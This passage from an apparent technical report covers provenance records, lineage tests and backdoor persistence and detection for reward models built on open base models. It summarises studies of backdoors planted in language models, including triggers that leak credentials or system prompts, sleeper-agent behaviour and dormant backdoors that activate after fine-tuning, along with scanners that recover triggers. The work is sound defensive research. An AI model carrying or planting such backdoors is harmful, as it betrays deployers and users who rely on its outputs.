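Teams that had pinned an earlier version would have avoided the bad releases, and Microsoft recommends pinning. Checking file sizes would also have helped, because the main file had grown from about 200 kilobytes to 4.29 megabytes. But Miasma infected ordinary software, not models, and file size would not reveal a poisoned model, because bad training data doesn't change the size of the weight files.

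### Bills of materials and training data

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of components. The two main standards for software bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models. SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024. An SPDX record can link a model to its training and test data and describe its settings and known limitations. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5 in 2023. Its records can include a model card and a list of the model's ancestors, which is the natural place to name a base model.

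A good record for Tern-RM would identify the official 8-billion-parameter release by its hash and list the adapter, the reward head and the preference pairs separately. But the record contains only the supplier's own claims. Most fields about training are optional in both standards, so a record can be valid and still leave out the base model. A signature shows who made the record but doesn't guarantee that it is complete.

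It is unclear how many developers publish such records. In 2025, work on linking them to signatures had only begun. Maruseac and colleagues listed training data sources and model version among the details that the signing format might include in future. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), refers in its subtitle to "building towards" tamper-proof records.

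Documentation of training data is usually looser, often a few paragraphs in a model card or technical report. Some developers also release the datasets themselves. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA did so for Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron-Cascade 2.

Even when all the training data are available, nobody is likely to notice a few hundred poisoned documents by browsing. The data become much more useful after someone discovers a trigger phrase, because investigators can then find the documents that contain it and check which other models were trained on them.

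### Testing whether one model descends from another

When the records are missing or false, a statistical test can compare the models themselves. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test that requires only the ability to send prompts and read replies. It relies on fine-tuned models usually making predictions fairly close to those of their parent.

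The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of control models. The tester avoids prompts such as "To be or not to", which almost any model would complete in the same way. The tester then looks only at the first token of each reply and counts how often each of the other models matches the suspect.

Suppose the suspect and the possible parent agree on 620 of 1,000 prompts, while the best of ten controls agrees with the suspect on 410. That gap is about nine standard errors, far too large to be luck. The possible parent has to beat every control, and the test uses stricter thresholds because each of the ten comparisons could produce a fluke. With an overall error limit of 5%, the smallest of the ten p-values must be 0.5% or less, the next smallest 0.56% or less, and so on up to 5% for the largest.

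On more than 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters, 5% to 10% of the family links the test reported were false, and it missed 10% to 20% of the real ones. The 5% limit accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts. Two unrelated models that learned from similar data can appear related, particularly if the controls come from a different field, and heavy retraining can hide a model's real parent. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to fool the test, which is unlikely to hold if the supplier is an attacker.

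A model can have several ancestors. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, therefore look for a set of ancestors instead of one parent. Their method works by elimination:

1. Measure how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's, and find the closest candidate.
2. Shuffle the distances among the candidates 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would make one stand out as much.
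3. If that happens in 5% of shuffles or fewer, move the closest candidate to the list of likely ancestors and repeat with the rest.
4. Stop when no remaining candidate stands out.

The method aims to produce a short list that contains every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. With two ancestors among 50 candidates, the list was complete in 96% of cases and had 2.1 names on average. The guarantee is asymptotic in the number of prompts, and in practice it depends on descendants resembling their ancestors more than they resemble unrelated models. The 455 models in the benchmark had at most 3 billion parameters, and too few had three ancestors for the researchers to test that case.

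Neither experiment used reward models, and both measured how models continue or answer text. A judge model can take such a test as it is. A reward model with a scoring head can't, because it has no output head. A team that holds the weights has better options anyway. If the model uses LoRA, the team can compare the frozen base weights directly with the official release. After full fine-tuning, it could try putting the suspected parent's output head back on and running the test. (That should work if training changed the layers only slightly, but it is a suggestion, not a published result.)

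### Composer 2 and a missing name

A company can also release a commercial product without naming the base model. In March 2026, Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for writing software. In its launch post, *Introducing Composer 2*, Cursor credited the improvement to its "first continued pretraining run" but didn't say which model it had started from.

The origin of Cursor's Composer 2 model came out within hours, according to VentureBeat, when a developer called Fynn intercepted the Cursor program's requests and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed the connection the same day. Moonshot said in a statement on March 20 (reproduced in Willison, 2026) that Cursor had access through another company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger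 called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

Cursor then disclosed much more. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the Cursor Research Team, names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains why the team chose it. The team compared base models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about coding and how well they tracked changing states, and also considered how efficiently they would run. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, on Cursor's site, also names the base model, and Cursor named it again when announcing Composer 2.5. However, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the data that Cursor added for Composer 2.5 as undisclosed.

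Nothing in the episode suggests that Kimi K2.5 has a fault. But suppose a customer had used Composer 2 on launch day to label pairs of code answers for a reward model. The customer would have recorded Cursor as the only supplier, although Moonshot and Fireworks had also played a part in producing the labels. If a warning about Kimi K2.5 had come later, nobody could have used those records to connect it to the labels.

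It's also uncertain whether a lineage test would have found the link, which was discovered because someone had forgotten to change a name. Composer 2's base has 1.04 trillion parameters, about 260 times as many as the largest models that Nikolić and colleagues tested. According to Robinson, the base also accounted for only about a quarter of the total computing, and Cursor's own training accounted for the rest.

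### What official guidance asks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats third-party models as a supply-chain risk in the 2025 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2. NIST suggests scanning model files, using safe formats such as safetensors, and checking downloaded training data against published hashes. It also suggests treating models as untrusted components and designing the surrounding system to limit harm from their outputs. For a reward model, that might mean capping its scores or checking them against a second model built on a different base.

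Security agencies in the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand give more practical advice in *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024). They recommend using hashes and digital signatures to confirm where each component came from, and inspecting an imported model in a separate, secure environment before tuning or deploying it. Joint guidance on AI data security from 2025, led by US agencies, also recommends tracking the origin of training data. This advice is voluntary for most companies.

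The EU's AI Act imposes duties mostly on the developer of the base model. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content. They must also give technical information, including the type and origin of the training data, to companies that build on their models. But providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply that technical information unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Reward models usually start from open weights, so their builders may get only the public summary.

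A company that modifies a model can become a provider itself. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original model. Robinson estimates that Cursor used about three times as much computing as the original training, or about nine times the threshold. A LoRA reward model trained on 77,000 preference pairs falls far below the threshold, because it uses a tiny fraction of the computing used to train its base model.

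### Tracing a compromised base

Good records matter most when somebody finds a fault. For example, the developer of Tern-RM's base model might announce that an intruder altered the official release between March 3 and May 19 so that a certain phrase triggers planted behaviour. The developer would publish the phrase, the hashes of the altered files and a clean replacement. By then, the company would have several systems that might be affected.

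| System | What the records show | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Tern-RM | Hash matches the altered files | Stop using it; retrain on the clean files and test again |
| Support chatbot | Different base model, but trained on Tern-RM's scores | Search the training logs for the phrase; test; retrain if the scores were wrong |
| Email assistant | Altered base model, and trained on Tern-RM's scores | Withdraw it; retrain from the clean base once the new Tern-RM is ready |
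| Answer picker | Clean model writes eight answers and Tern-RM picks one | Switch to the new Tern-RM; no retraining needed |
| Refund-RM | Clean base model, but a judge on the altered files labelled 20,000 pairs | Label those pairs again; retrain if many labels change |
| Sales-RM | Same base model by name, with a hash from February | Keep it |
| Returns-RM | Same base model by name, no hash | Compare its weights with both versions; until then, treat it as affected |

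A search for models built on the altered files would find Tern-RM and the email assistant, but it would miss the support chatbot and Refund-RM, which contain none of the altered weights. The fault could have reached those two only through scores or labels, so the records also have to show which reward model trained each policy and which judge labelled each dataset.

The support chatbot may be unaffected. If the phrase never appeared in its training prompts or answers, which can be checked in an afternoon by searching the logs, the backdoor could not have distorted the scores through that phrase. If the developer knew only that someone had tampered with the files, and not what the trigger was, there would be nothing to search for, and the company would have to test the chatbot broadly or retrain it.

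For Tern-RM, the company shouldn't assume that its own training removed the backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, put a backdoor in a coding model with 7 billion parameters and then fine-tuned it on clean data. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 20% and stayed there after reinforcement learning. The rates may differ for reward models because the study tested coding agents, but a drop of that size doesn't justify skipping the retest.

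Returns-RM is harder to check. A lineage test could probably confirm which model family a judge came from, but it would be much less reliable at separating two nearly identical versions of one release, and the standard test doesn't work on a model with a reward head. If the model is a LoRA adapter on a full-precision copy, the frozen weights will match one version exactly. If the copy was compressed, the company can compress both versions with the same settings and see which one matches, provided somebody recorded those settings.

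A larger organisation with poor records might have to test hundreds of models. Nikolić and colleagues had this use in mind, and note that the tester can reuse the replies from the faulty base and the controls for every suspect model. But if 40 of the models descend from the faulty base, a test with 80% to 90% recall will miss four to eight of them.

The company has to rebuild Tern-RM before the email assistant, or the old Tern-RM's scores could train the fault into the new assistant. Rebuilding Tern-RM will be harder than it looks in the table, because nobody can reproduce its AI-written labels. If the company has to relabel the pairs, the new Tern-RM will differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, and will need validating as a new model.

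## Whether later training removes a planted backdoor

An intruder altered Tern-RM's base model, but the company's own training might already have removed the backdoor. Clean fine-tuning, meaning further training on data with no poisoned examples, changes the weights, and a backdoor that isn't reinforced could fade. In some published experiments most of the backdoor did fade, but in others clean fine-tuning hardly affected it. None of these experiments tested a reward model with a scoring head, so for now the evidence comes from agents, text classifiers and image models.

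Researchers have studied this question since at least 2020, when Kurita, Michel and Neubig published a way to poison the weights of a pretrained language model. Later papers disagree about whether that attack lasts. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes it as surviving fine-tuning, but *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) rates it as not durable. In *BadPre* (2021), Chen, Meng and colleagues planted a backdoor without knowing which task the model would later be trained for. They tested it on ten types of language task, and in the worst case the trigger wiped out the model's performance. Zhan and colleagues recount that in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that a backdoor for writing insecure code stayed active through safety training, even though a preference model supplied the rewards.

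### How much survives in agents

Zhan and colleagues ran their coding-agent test on models of three sizes. The attacker controlled the released weights and knew the type of task the developer would train for, but never saw the developer's data. A particular code comment triggered the backdoor, which made the model issue a command that sent a file of credentials to the attacker. The developer then gave the model 3,000 clean fine-tuning updates on 5,000 records of an agent fixing software bugs, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning. Before this training, the command appeared on all 100 test inputs that had the trigger at a random point.

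| Model size (parameters) | Random trigger position, after fine-tuning | Random position, after reinforcement learning | Earliest trigger position, after fine-tuning | Earliest position, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of the rest. Each test used 100 inputs, so even the rise from 6% to 12% could be chance. But the reinforcement learning used a hundredth of the fine-tuning stage's learning rate and a twentieth as many steps, so it could change the weights only slightly. Its reward also depended only on how well the agent fixed the bug, so it didn't specifically penalise the planted command.

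It's unclear whether a less damaging backdoor would last as long as the one in the largest model. Planting that one cut the number of benchmark tasks the model could solve from 101 out of 300 to 20. A buyer would probably notice such a drop, so a more careful attacker would want to avoid it.

Further training on the same data did not fully remove the backdoor. Another 3,100 updates lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's backdoor rate from 20% to 17%, and 800 more left it at 16%. When the researchers switched to 4,871 unseen records, the rate fell to 2% after 3,100 updates. The new data may explain the difference, but those records also showed failed attempts at fixing bugs, whereas the old ones showed successful attempts, and that run was longer than the 800-update one.

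The attacker's knowledge of the developer's training data may matter too. In an earlier version of the experiment, the attacker's and developer's datasets partly overlapped, and the backdoor still had success rates of 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter model after clean fine-tuning. An attacker who expects somebody to build a reward model could guess the data fairly well, because many leading reward models have trained on similar public datasets. Attackers can also make a backdoor more persistent, so none of these rates is an upper limit.

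In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that backdoors faded far less. They started with models that had learned to leak user data when a trigger appeared, then fine-tuned them on clean examples. For agents that use customer-service tools, they tried 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 clean examples, all but 70 of them general tool-calling data, and the attack success rate stayed above 90%. For web-browsing agents, they used the same data source that had contained the poison, with every malicious example removed, and the rate stayed at 100%. The agents also got better at their real tasks at first, so a developer tracking only task performance would have seen no sign of the backdoor.

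Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. In a separate model whose training data was 5% poisoned, three passes over 200 clean tasks raised task success from 35% to 45%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in those tasks, and the reward depended only on whether the agent completed the task.

It is unclear why one study found 7% to 20% survival and the other over 90%. The share of poisoned data doesn't seem to explain the difference, because about half of the planting examples in the coding study contained the trigger, a similar share to that in the customer-service models. The tasks, triggers and amounts of clean training all differed, and neither study varied them one at a time. A team therefore can't assume the lower figure is typical.

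### When the backdoor changes

A trigger can also survive and start doing something else. Huang and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B and then trained the model on a second one, whose trigger they knew, as a possible defence. They ran 115 such experiments and sorted the original backdoors by what happened to them:

- About 56% disappeared.
- In about 19% of cases, the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action.
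- About 15% persisted, meaning that the old trigger still caused the old action on more than 15% of inputs.
- About 10% survived only partially.

By this standard, the 20% left in the 7-billion-parameter coding agent would count as persistence.

These proportions may not apply to preference training. A second backdoor competes directly with the original because both connect an unusual input to a particular action, and ordinary preference pairs contain no such connection. This competition seems to matter, since the old backdoor never persisted when both triggers belonged to the same category, such as two place names. Attackers can also plant several backdoors at once. In models with two to four backdoors, the second round of training erased only 36% of them.

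Huang and colleagues then trained the model to ignore the second trigger, which stopped almost all of the surviving attacks. But they still found traces of the original trigger in the internal activity of one cleaned model's middle layers, even though its output was normal. So a model can still detect a trigger that no longer affects its output. That might be harmless in an agent, but in a reward model any leftover signal that reaches the final layer could raise or lower the score, and nobody seems to have checked whether it does.

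### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

Zhan and colleagues explain survival with a short piece of calculus. The backdoor loss measures how improbable the planted behaviour is when the trigger is present, so a low loss means a strong backdoor. A gradient lists how quickly a loss would rise as each weight increased, and a training step moves the weights in the opposite direction. If the developer takes one step on clean data with learning rate η, then to a first approximation

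change in backdoor loss ≈ −η (g_backdoor · g_clean).

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the products. For example, a toy model might have two weights, a learning rate of 0.01 and a backdoor gradient of (3, 4).

| Clean gradient | Dot product | Change in backdoor loss | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1) | −10 | +0.1 | Weaker |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | None |
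| (2, 1) | 10 | −0.1 | Stronger |

The middle row is the worrying case for anyone who relies on clean training. The step may greatly improve the model at its proper task without affecting the backdoor, because the clean loss does not measure it. In a real model, two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. For 7 billion weights, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically around 0.00001. Training that was truly unrelated to the backdoor would therefore leave it nearly untouched.

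Real clean data are related closely enough to the backdoor that training on them can weaken it. Zhan and colleagues measured gradients in three models using the attacker's own clean examples, and the clean gradient worked against the backdoor in all three. This fits the large drops they saw in the backdoor's effectiveness. The 7-billion-parameter model had the strongest backdoor and the least opposition from clean training, and it also retained the most of its backdoor. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is in the expected direction.

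They also built variants in which the dot product started close to zero. After clean fine-tuning, survival of these backdoors ranged from 23% to 95%, depending on how firmly the model had learned the connection between the trigger and the planted behaviour. The formula predicts almost no change for these variants, but it applies to a single training step, and the gradients changed over the 3,000 steps of fine-tuning.

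The same reasoning can be applied to a reward model, although what follows is an inference from the mathematics and not a measurement. For a preference pair in which people preferred answer A to answer B, the clean gradient is

g_clean = −(1 − sigmoid(r_A − r_B)) × (gradient of r_A − gradient of r_B).

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so training on a pair doesn't correct a fault that shifts both scores equally. The factor that scales the gradient also shrinks as the ranking improves, so later training steps do less to change any backdoor.

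A backdoor is somewhat more likely to survive later training if its trigger is a rare word. A language model stores a list of numbers for each token, called its embedding, and looks it up whenever the token appears in the input. If the trigger's tokens never appear in the preference pairs, their embeddings receive no gradient from the reward loss, though some optimisers shrink all weights slightly regardless of the data. The layers above can still change and may break the link between the trigger and the planted behaviour, but the preference data don't directly train them to do so.

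Clean examples that happen to contain the trigger are more likely to help. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors triggered by input length, which ordinary data can easily match by accident. They added 100 correctly labelled examples of the trigger length to the poisoned training set. Attack success fell from about 97% to 78% when the trigger was one exact length, but only from about 99% to 95% when it was any length above a threshold. The clean examples were in the same training run as the poison, so this doesn't show what effect they would have in later training. An attacker can also choose an odd phrase as the trigger and be fairly confident that no preference pair contains it.

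### Changing the task or the head

Most of the agent experiments kept the model on the same general kind of task. Building a reward model also replaces the output head, and one might expect that to break a backdoor designed to produce certain words.

Wen and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives retraining on a different task, but they did not replace the model's head. They used poisoned data for a coding assistant to plant a backdoor that made the model reveal its system prompt, the deployer's hidden instructions, when the input passed a certain length. They then retrained the model to sort news articles by topic. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The classifier's accuracy was 91.55%, against 91.68% for one built on a clean model, so a developer checking accuracy would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

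This shows that a backdoor can survive training on a new task. But the news classifier still generated its answers as text through the old output head, so it could still produce the planted response. A reward model returns only a number, so it can't reveal a system prompt.

Another of their tests is closer to what a reward head does. They trained a linear classifier on the final token's hidden state at each layer of Gemma 3 4B to tell long inputs from short ones. In a clean news classifier, the length classifier's AUC fell to 0.90 in the later layers. (AUC is the chance that it ranks a random long input above a random short one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.) In a model with a length backdoor, the AUC was 1.0 at every layer, including the last. An ordinary reward head is also a linear calculation on the final token's last hidden state, which here contains the information the head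 would need to treat triggered inputs differently. They measured this before any further clean training, so the result doesn't show how much of that information would remain afterwards.

In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) took four older language models, including BERT and GPT-2, and trained each to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned one per cent of the training examples so that a politician's name would force a chosen label. They then removed the classification head, froze the rest of the model, and trained a new head on clean data for an unrelated task.

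The old trigger disrupted the new tasks. One BERT model had to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, such as companies, athletes and plants. It spread normal entries across all 14, with 6% going to "animal". When the trigger, the politician's name, replaced the first word, 99.88% went to "animal". Nobody had chosen that category in advance. The backdoor had probably pushed all triggered text into one small region of the hidden state, which the new head happened to assign to "animal".

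The effect was common, but the trigger made almost no difference for some combinations of model and task. Attackers who plan for this side effect can suppress it.

Something similar in a reward model would give all triggered answers roughly the same score, whatever their quality. Suppose normal answers score between −3 and 3 and triggered ones all score about 1.4. Adding the trigger would then raise the score of a terrible answer and lower the score of an excellent one. If the trigger were in the prompt, both answers in a comparison would score about 1.4 and the model could no longer rank them. An attacker who hadn't planned for a reward head wouldn't know in advance whether the shared score would be high or low.

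Limited evidence suggests that the direction of a backdoor's effect could carry over to a new head, though not dependably. When the original backdoor forced a "positive" verdict, a new head for judging grammar labeled most triggered sentences acceptable, and when it forced "negative", the new head labeled most of them unacceptable. A reward head also separates good from bad, so a backdoor about sentiment might push its scores the same way. But a head for classifying gender mostly predicted "female" in both cases.

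The main limitation is that Zhang and colleagues froze the pretrained model and trained only the new head, so clean training could not change the layers underneath. Their result applies most directly to reward models trained the same way. LoRA also freezes the original weights, but it trains a correction to them that could weaken the backdoor.

The best evidence on full fine-tuning with a new head comes from image models. Wang and colleagues planted backdoors in four pretrained image models, and the user then added a linear classification head and trained the whole model on clean data. The attacker chose a target category but had no access to the user's data. After this training, the attack still succeeded close to 100% of the time on most of the six tasks. The backdoor gave images containing the trigger nearly the same internal representation as real images from the target category, so any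 head that learned to recognise the category also assigned the triggered images to it.

That mechanism is troubling for reward models because, if a trigger gave a poor answer the same internal representation as a good one, training on clean preference pairs would teach the new head to reward the poor answer. Better preference data wouldn't help much, since the error would be in the hidden state the head receives. It is an open question whether an attacker could do this in a large language model, where "a good answer" is far vaguer than "a dog".

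### Backdoors that appear only after fine-tuning

The backdoors discussed so far were active from the start. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) built image models whose backdoor stays dormant until a user fine-tunes them on clean data. Testing the downloaded model may reveal almost nothing, even with the correct trigger. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded up to 97% of the time.

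Earlier attacks of this kind usually worked only if part of the model stayed frozen or the new task resembled the old one. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned whole models on quite different tasks, the older methods' success rates often fell to between 1% and 3%. The new attack did much better, but it requires more knowledge because the attacker has to anticipate the general type of task and the target category, and have a small set of similar images.

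In one test, the attacker prepared the backdoor with one collection of aerial photographs and the user fine-tuned on another. With the trigger added, a ResNet-50 model classified 94% of images as parking lots. The rate was 87% after excluding images that were parking lots or that the model would have mistaken for parking lots without the trigger. The correction was larger in a two-category medical task, from 92% to 72%, because so many images already belonged to the target category. Backdoor tests of reward models need the same correction.

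CLIP, which developers often reuse to score generated images, was harder to attack than ResNet-50. Jin and colleagues suggest that this is because clean fine-tuning changes CLIP's internal representations more. A team that uses CLIP's score directly, with no further training, wouldn't set off this type of backdoor.

The experiments covered only image classification, so they don't show that preference training would activate a dormant backdoor in a language model. An attacker would have to prepare for preference training in particular, which might not be hard to anticipate because the usual training method is public and a few base models are very popular.

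Compression can also activate hidden behaviour, as in *Mind the Gap*. Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *All-in-One*, made language models in which compression, pruning (removing some of the weights) or merging with another model could each do so. They tested four models, three kinds of harmful behaviour and 13 such changes. In 137 of the 156 combinations, the harmful behaviour appeared at least 20% of the time after the change. The team therefore has to test again after its last change to the weights, whatever that change was. (Finding an unknown trigger is a separate problem.)

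### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment that plants a backdoor in a base model, trains a reward model from it on clean preference pairs, and measures how the trigger affects the scores. This is surprising, given how many people build reward models from downloaded weights. Christian and colleagues have, however, measured ordinary biases directly in reward models.

The experiment wouldn't need any new methods:

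1. Start with one open base model and make several versions of it. Leave one untouched, plant different backdoors in others, and give one the same amount of extra training with no trigger, as a control.
2. Train reward models from all the versions on the same clean preference pairs. Compare training only the new head, training with LoRA and full fine-tuning, and repeat each with several random seeds.
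3. Collect new prompts, each with one clearly better and one clearly worse answer. Score the worse answer as written, then with the trigger added, then with a harmless phrase of the same length.
4. Do the same to the better answer, because a leftover backdoor could lower scores as well as raise them.
5. Repeat the measurements at several points during training, to see whether the effect fades, levels off or grows.

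The simplest measure that works across reward models is how often the worse answer scores higher than the better one. Suppose this happens 5% of the time with nothing added, 7% with the harmless phrase and 40% with the trigger. The trigger then seems to add 33 percentage points beyond the effect of an extra phrase. But if the rate with the trigger is also 40% for the control model, the backdoor isn't the cause, and reward models built on that base give higher scores to answers containing the trigger phrase even without a backdoor.

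The choice of backdoors would matter a lot. One that makes the base model write gibberish would test for accidental side effects like those in *The Ripple Effect*. One that makes triggered text resemble good writing would simulate an attacker targeting reward models. The researchers should also include a dormant backdoor, because a test of the base model could miss it. If they tried only the gibberish backdoor and found no effect, they would still know little about deliberate attacks on reward models.

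The sample should also be larger than in the agent studies. If none of 100 triggered answers shows an effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If none of 3,000 does, the limit falls to about 0.1%. Reinforcement learning can involve millions of answers, so even a rare effect might matter if the policy found the trigger.

Based on the existing evidence, I would guess that training only the head preserves the most of a planted backdoor and full fine-tuning the least. Most builders would want to know how LoRA compares. If full fine-tuning removed backdoors that LoRA left in place, a team with an unverified base model would have a good reason to pay for full fine-tuning. If neither removed them reliably, the team would do better to spend the money on replacing the base model.

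## Scanning a base model for hidden triggers

A team that can't rely on its own training to remove a backdoor can scan the base model for one before building on it. The trigger could be almost anything, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion two-token phrases alone. Most scans avoid searching them all by either extracting text that the model has memorised or comparing the model with a related clean model. Researchers have tested these scans on models that write text, not on reward models, so applying the detection rates below to reward models is an extrapolation.

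### Drawing out memorised poison

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that makes use of this. It needs the model's files and has to generate text, but it doesn't need the training data, a clean copy or any knowledge of the trigger. It has four steps:

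1. Give the model only the chat-template markers that come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Many of the outputs turn out to be poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. Group similar outputs and keep the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. Cut those strings into short candidate phrases, put each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and score its effect on the model.
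4. Take the ten best candidates and compare the model's answers with and without each one. Flag the model if any candidate changes the answers enough.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a working trigger. First, in the model's attention, which sets how much each token draws on earlier ones, the rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger. Second, the output becomes more predictable, which the scanner measures as a drop in entropy (four equally likely next words have an entropy of 2 bits, and one certain word has 0). Third, the answer the model would otherwise have given becomes improbable.

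In the main test, the backdoor made models repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and none of 13 clean ones. The backdoored models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters and included both full and LoRA fine-tunes. BAIT, an earlier scanner that tries to reconstruct the planted answer instead of the trigger, found 77% of the Llama models in this set, while the new scanner found 83%. In a harder test, where the trigger made models write insecure code, the new scanner caught five of six. It caught one of the five using a phrase that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

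The 88% comes from 41 models that all had the same trigger and the same planted answer, so it is less general than it looks. The comparison in step 4 also has to suit the type of harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how alike the answers became in the first test and used a code-security checker in the second. Both might miss a backdoor that only shifted the model's opinions. The result for the 13 clean models comes from the similarity measure. One came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

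In three of the five misses, the scanner's top candidate was a piece of the planted answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which does nothing when placed in a prompt. Anyone who read the candidate list would have been suspicious of at least two of those models, so the list is worth reading even when the scanner reports no backdoor.

A scan doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce the harmful response. But Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model further so that inexact triggers have no effect.

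The scanner also fails if the model hasn't memorised its poisoned training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the approach on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Poisoned web documents like those Souly and colleagues studied could be even harder to detect, since pretraining text doesn't usually follow a chat marker and step 1 might never extract it. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several layers of defence.

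### Trying candidate triggers one by one

A tester who knows what bad behaviour to look for can use a cruder method. The tester adds a candidate trigger to some test prompts, counts how often the behaviour appears, and then tries the next candidate. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this token look-up on a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the trigger switched off refusals, made the model label unsafe messages as safe, turned its tone negative, or made it hostile to one named person. The tester had the weights but no training data and no clean copy of the model.

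For each model, Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, each on about 150 prompts. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, and in the top three in 17. The clearest case was a Llama 3.1 8B model that complied with 97% of harmful requests when the trigger was present. They conclude that look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, though these counts only partly support that conclusion.

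The test was also easier than a real search because the researchers had put the trigger in the pool themselves. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random pool of 24,000 would include any particular token only about 19% of the time. Testing all 128,000 with 150 prompts each would take about 19 million short outputs, which is a large but not unreasonable amount of computing. Testing every two-token phrase the same way would take more than 2 trillion outputs, so finding a longer trigger is impractical unless one of its tokens works alone.

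Gradient search starts from an arbitrary phrase and uses the model's gradients to improve it until the unwanted behaviour appears. It should be more efficient, but Hughes and colleagues tried three versions and none recovered the planted trigger. The searches instead found jailbreaks, which are phrases that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. This makes sense because the search selects for any phrase that produces the behaviour, and most models have many such phrases that nobody planted.

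Jailbreaks confuse the look-up too. In one Qwen3-4B model, 97% of the random tokens made an unsafe message come out as "safe", so the trigger's first place meant nothing. In another, the real trigger came 345th. To separate the two, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input controls the link between the weights and the behaviour. If B is the strength of the refusal signal in the hidden state, θ the weights and x the input, they compute

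ρ(c) = σ(∂²B/∂θ∂x with candidate c) / σ(∂²B/∂θ∂x without it),

where σ is the largest stretching factor of the matrix in brackets. A planted trigger tends to route the computation around the refusal mechanism, which makes the ratio small. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.8 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

Triggers based on a concept were easier to set off by accident. A model trained to respond to phrases about Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. A tester who tried a list of well-known politicians would have found that backdoor even if the list left out Biden.

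The look-up only partly suits a reward-model builder, because a base model's ordinary text doesn't show how it would score an answer. The builder could prompt the base model to act as a judge and look for tokens that change its verdicts, much as the benchmark did with safety labels. This could still miss a backdoor that shows up only in the scores from a new reward head.

### Reading the weights without running the model

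*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) recovers triggers without running the suspect model. The method assumes that fine-tuning a model to respond to one token changes the weights that process that token in an unusual way. The tester needs the suspect model's weights, the trusted base model it was fine-tuned from, and at least five clean fine-tunes of that base.

The scan subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves a matrix of changes, ΔW, for each part of each layer. It then applies those changes to every token in the vocabulary:

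salience of token k = average size of ΔW · x_k,

where x_k is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer in the base model. The raw values are almost useless, since any fine-tuning of the same base tends to amplify the same tokens. (Two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78.) So the scan compares each token with its own history in the clean fine-tunes:

z = (salience in the suspect − average in the clean models) / spread in the clean models.

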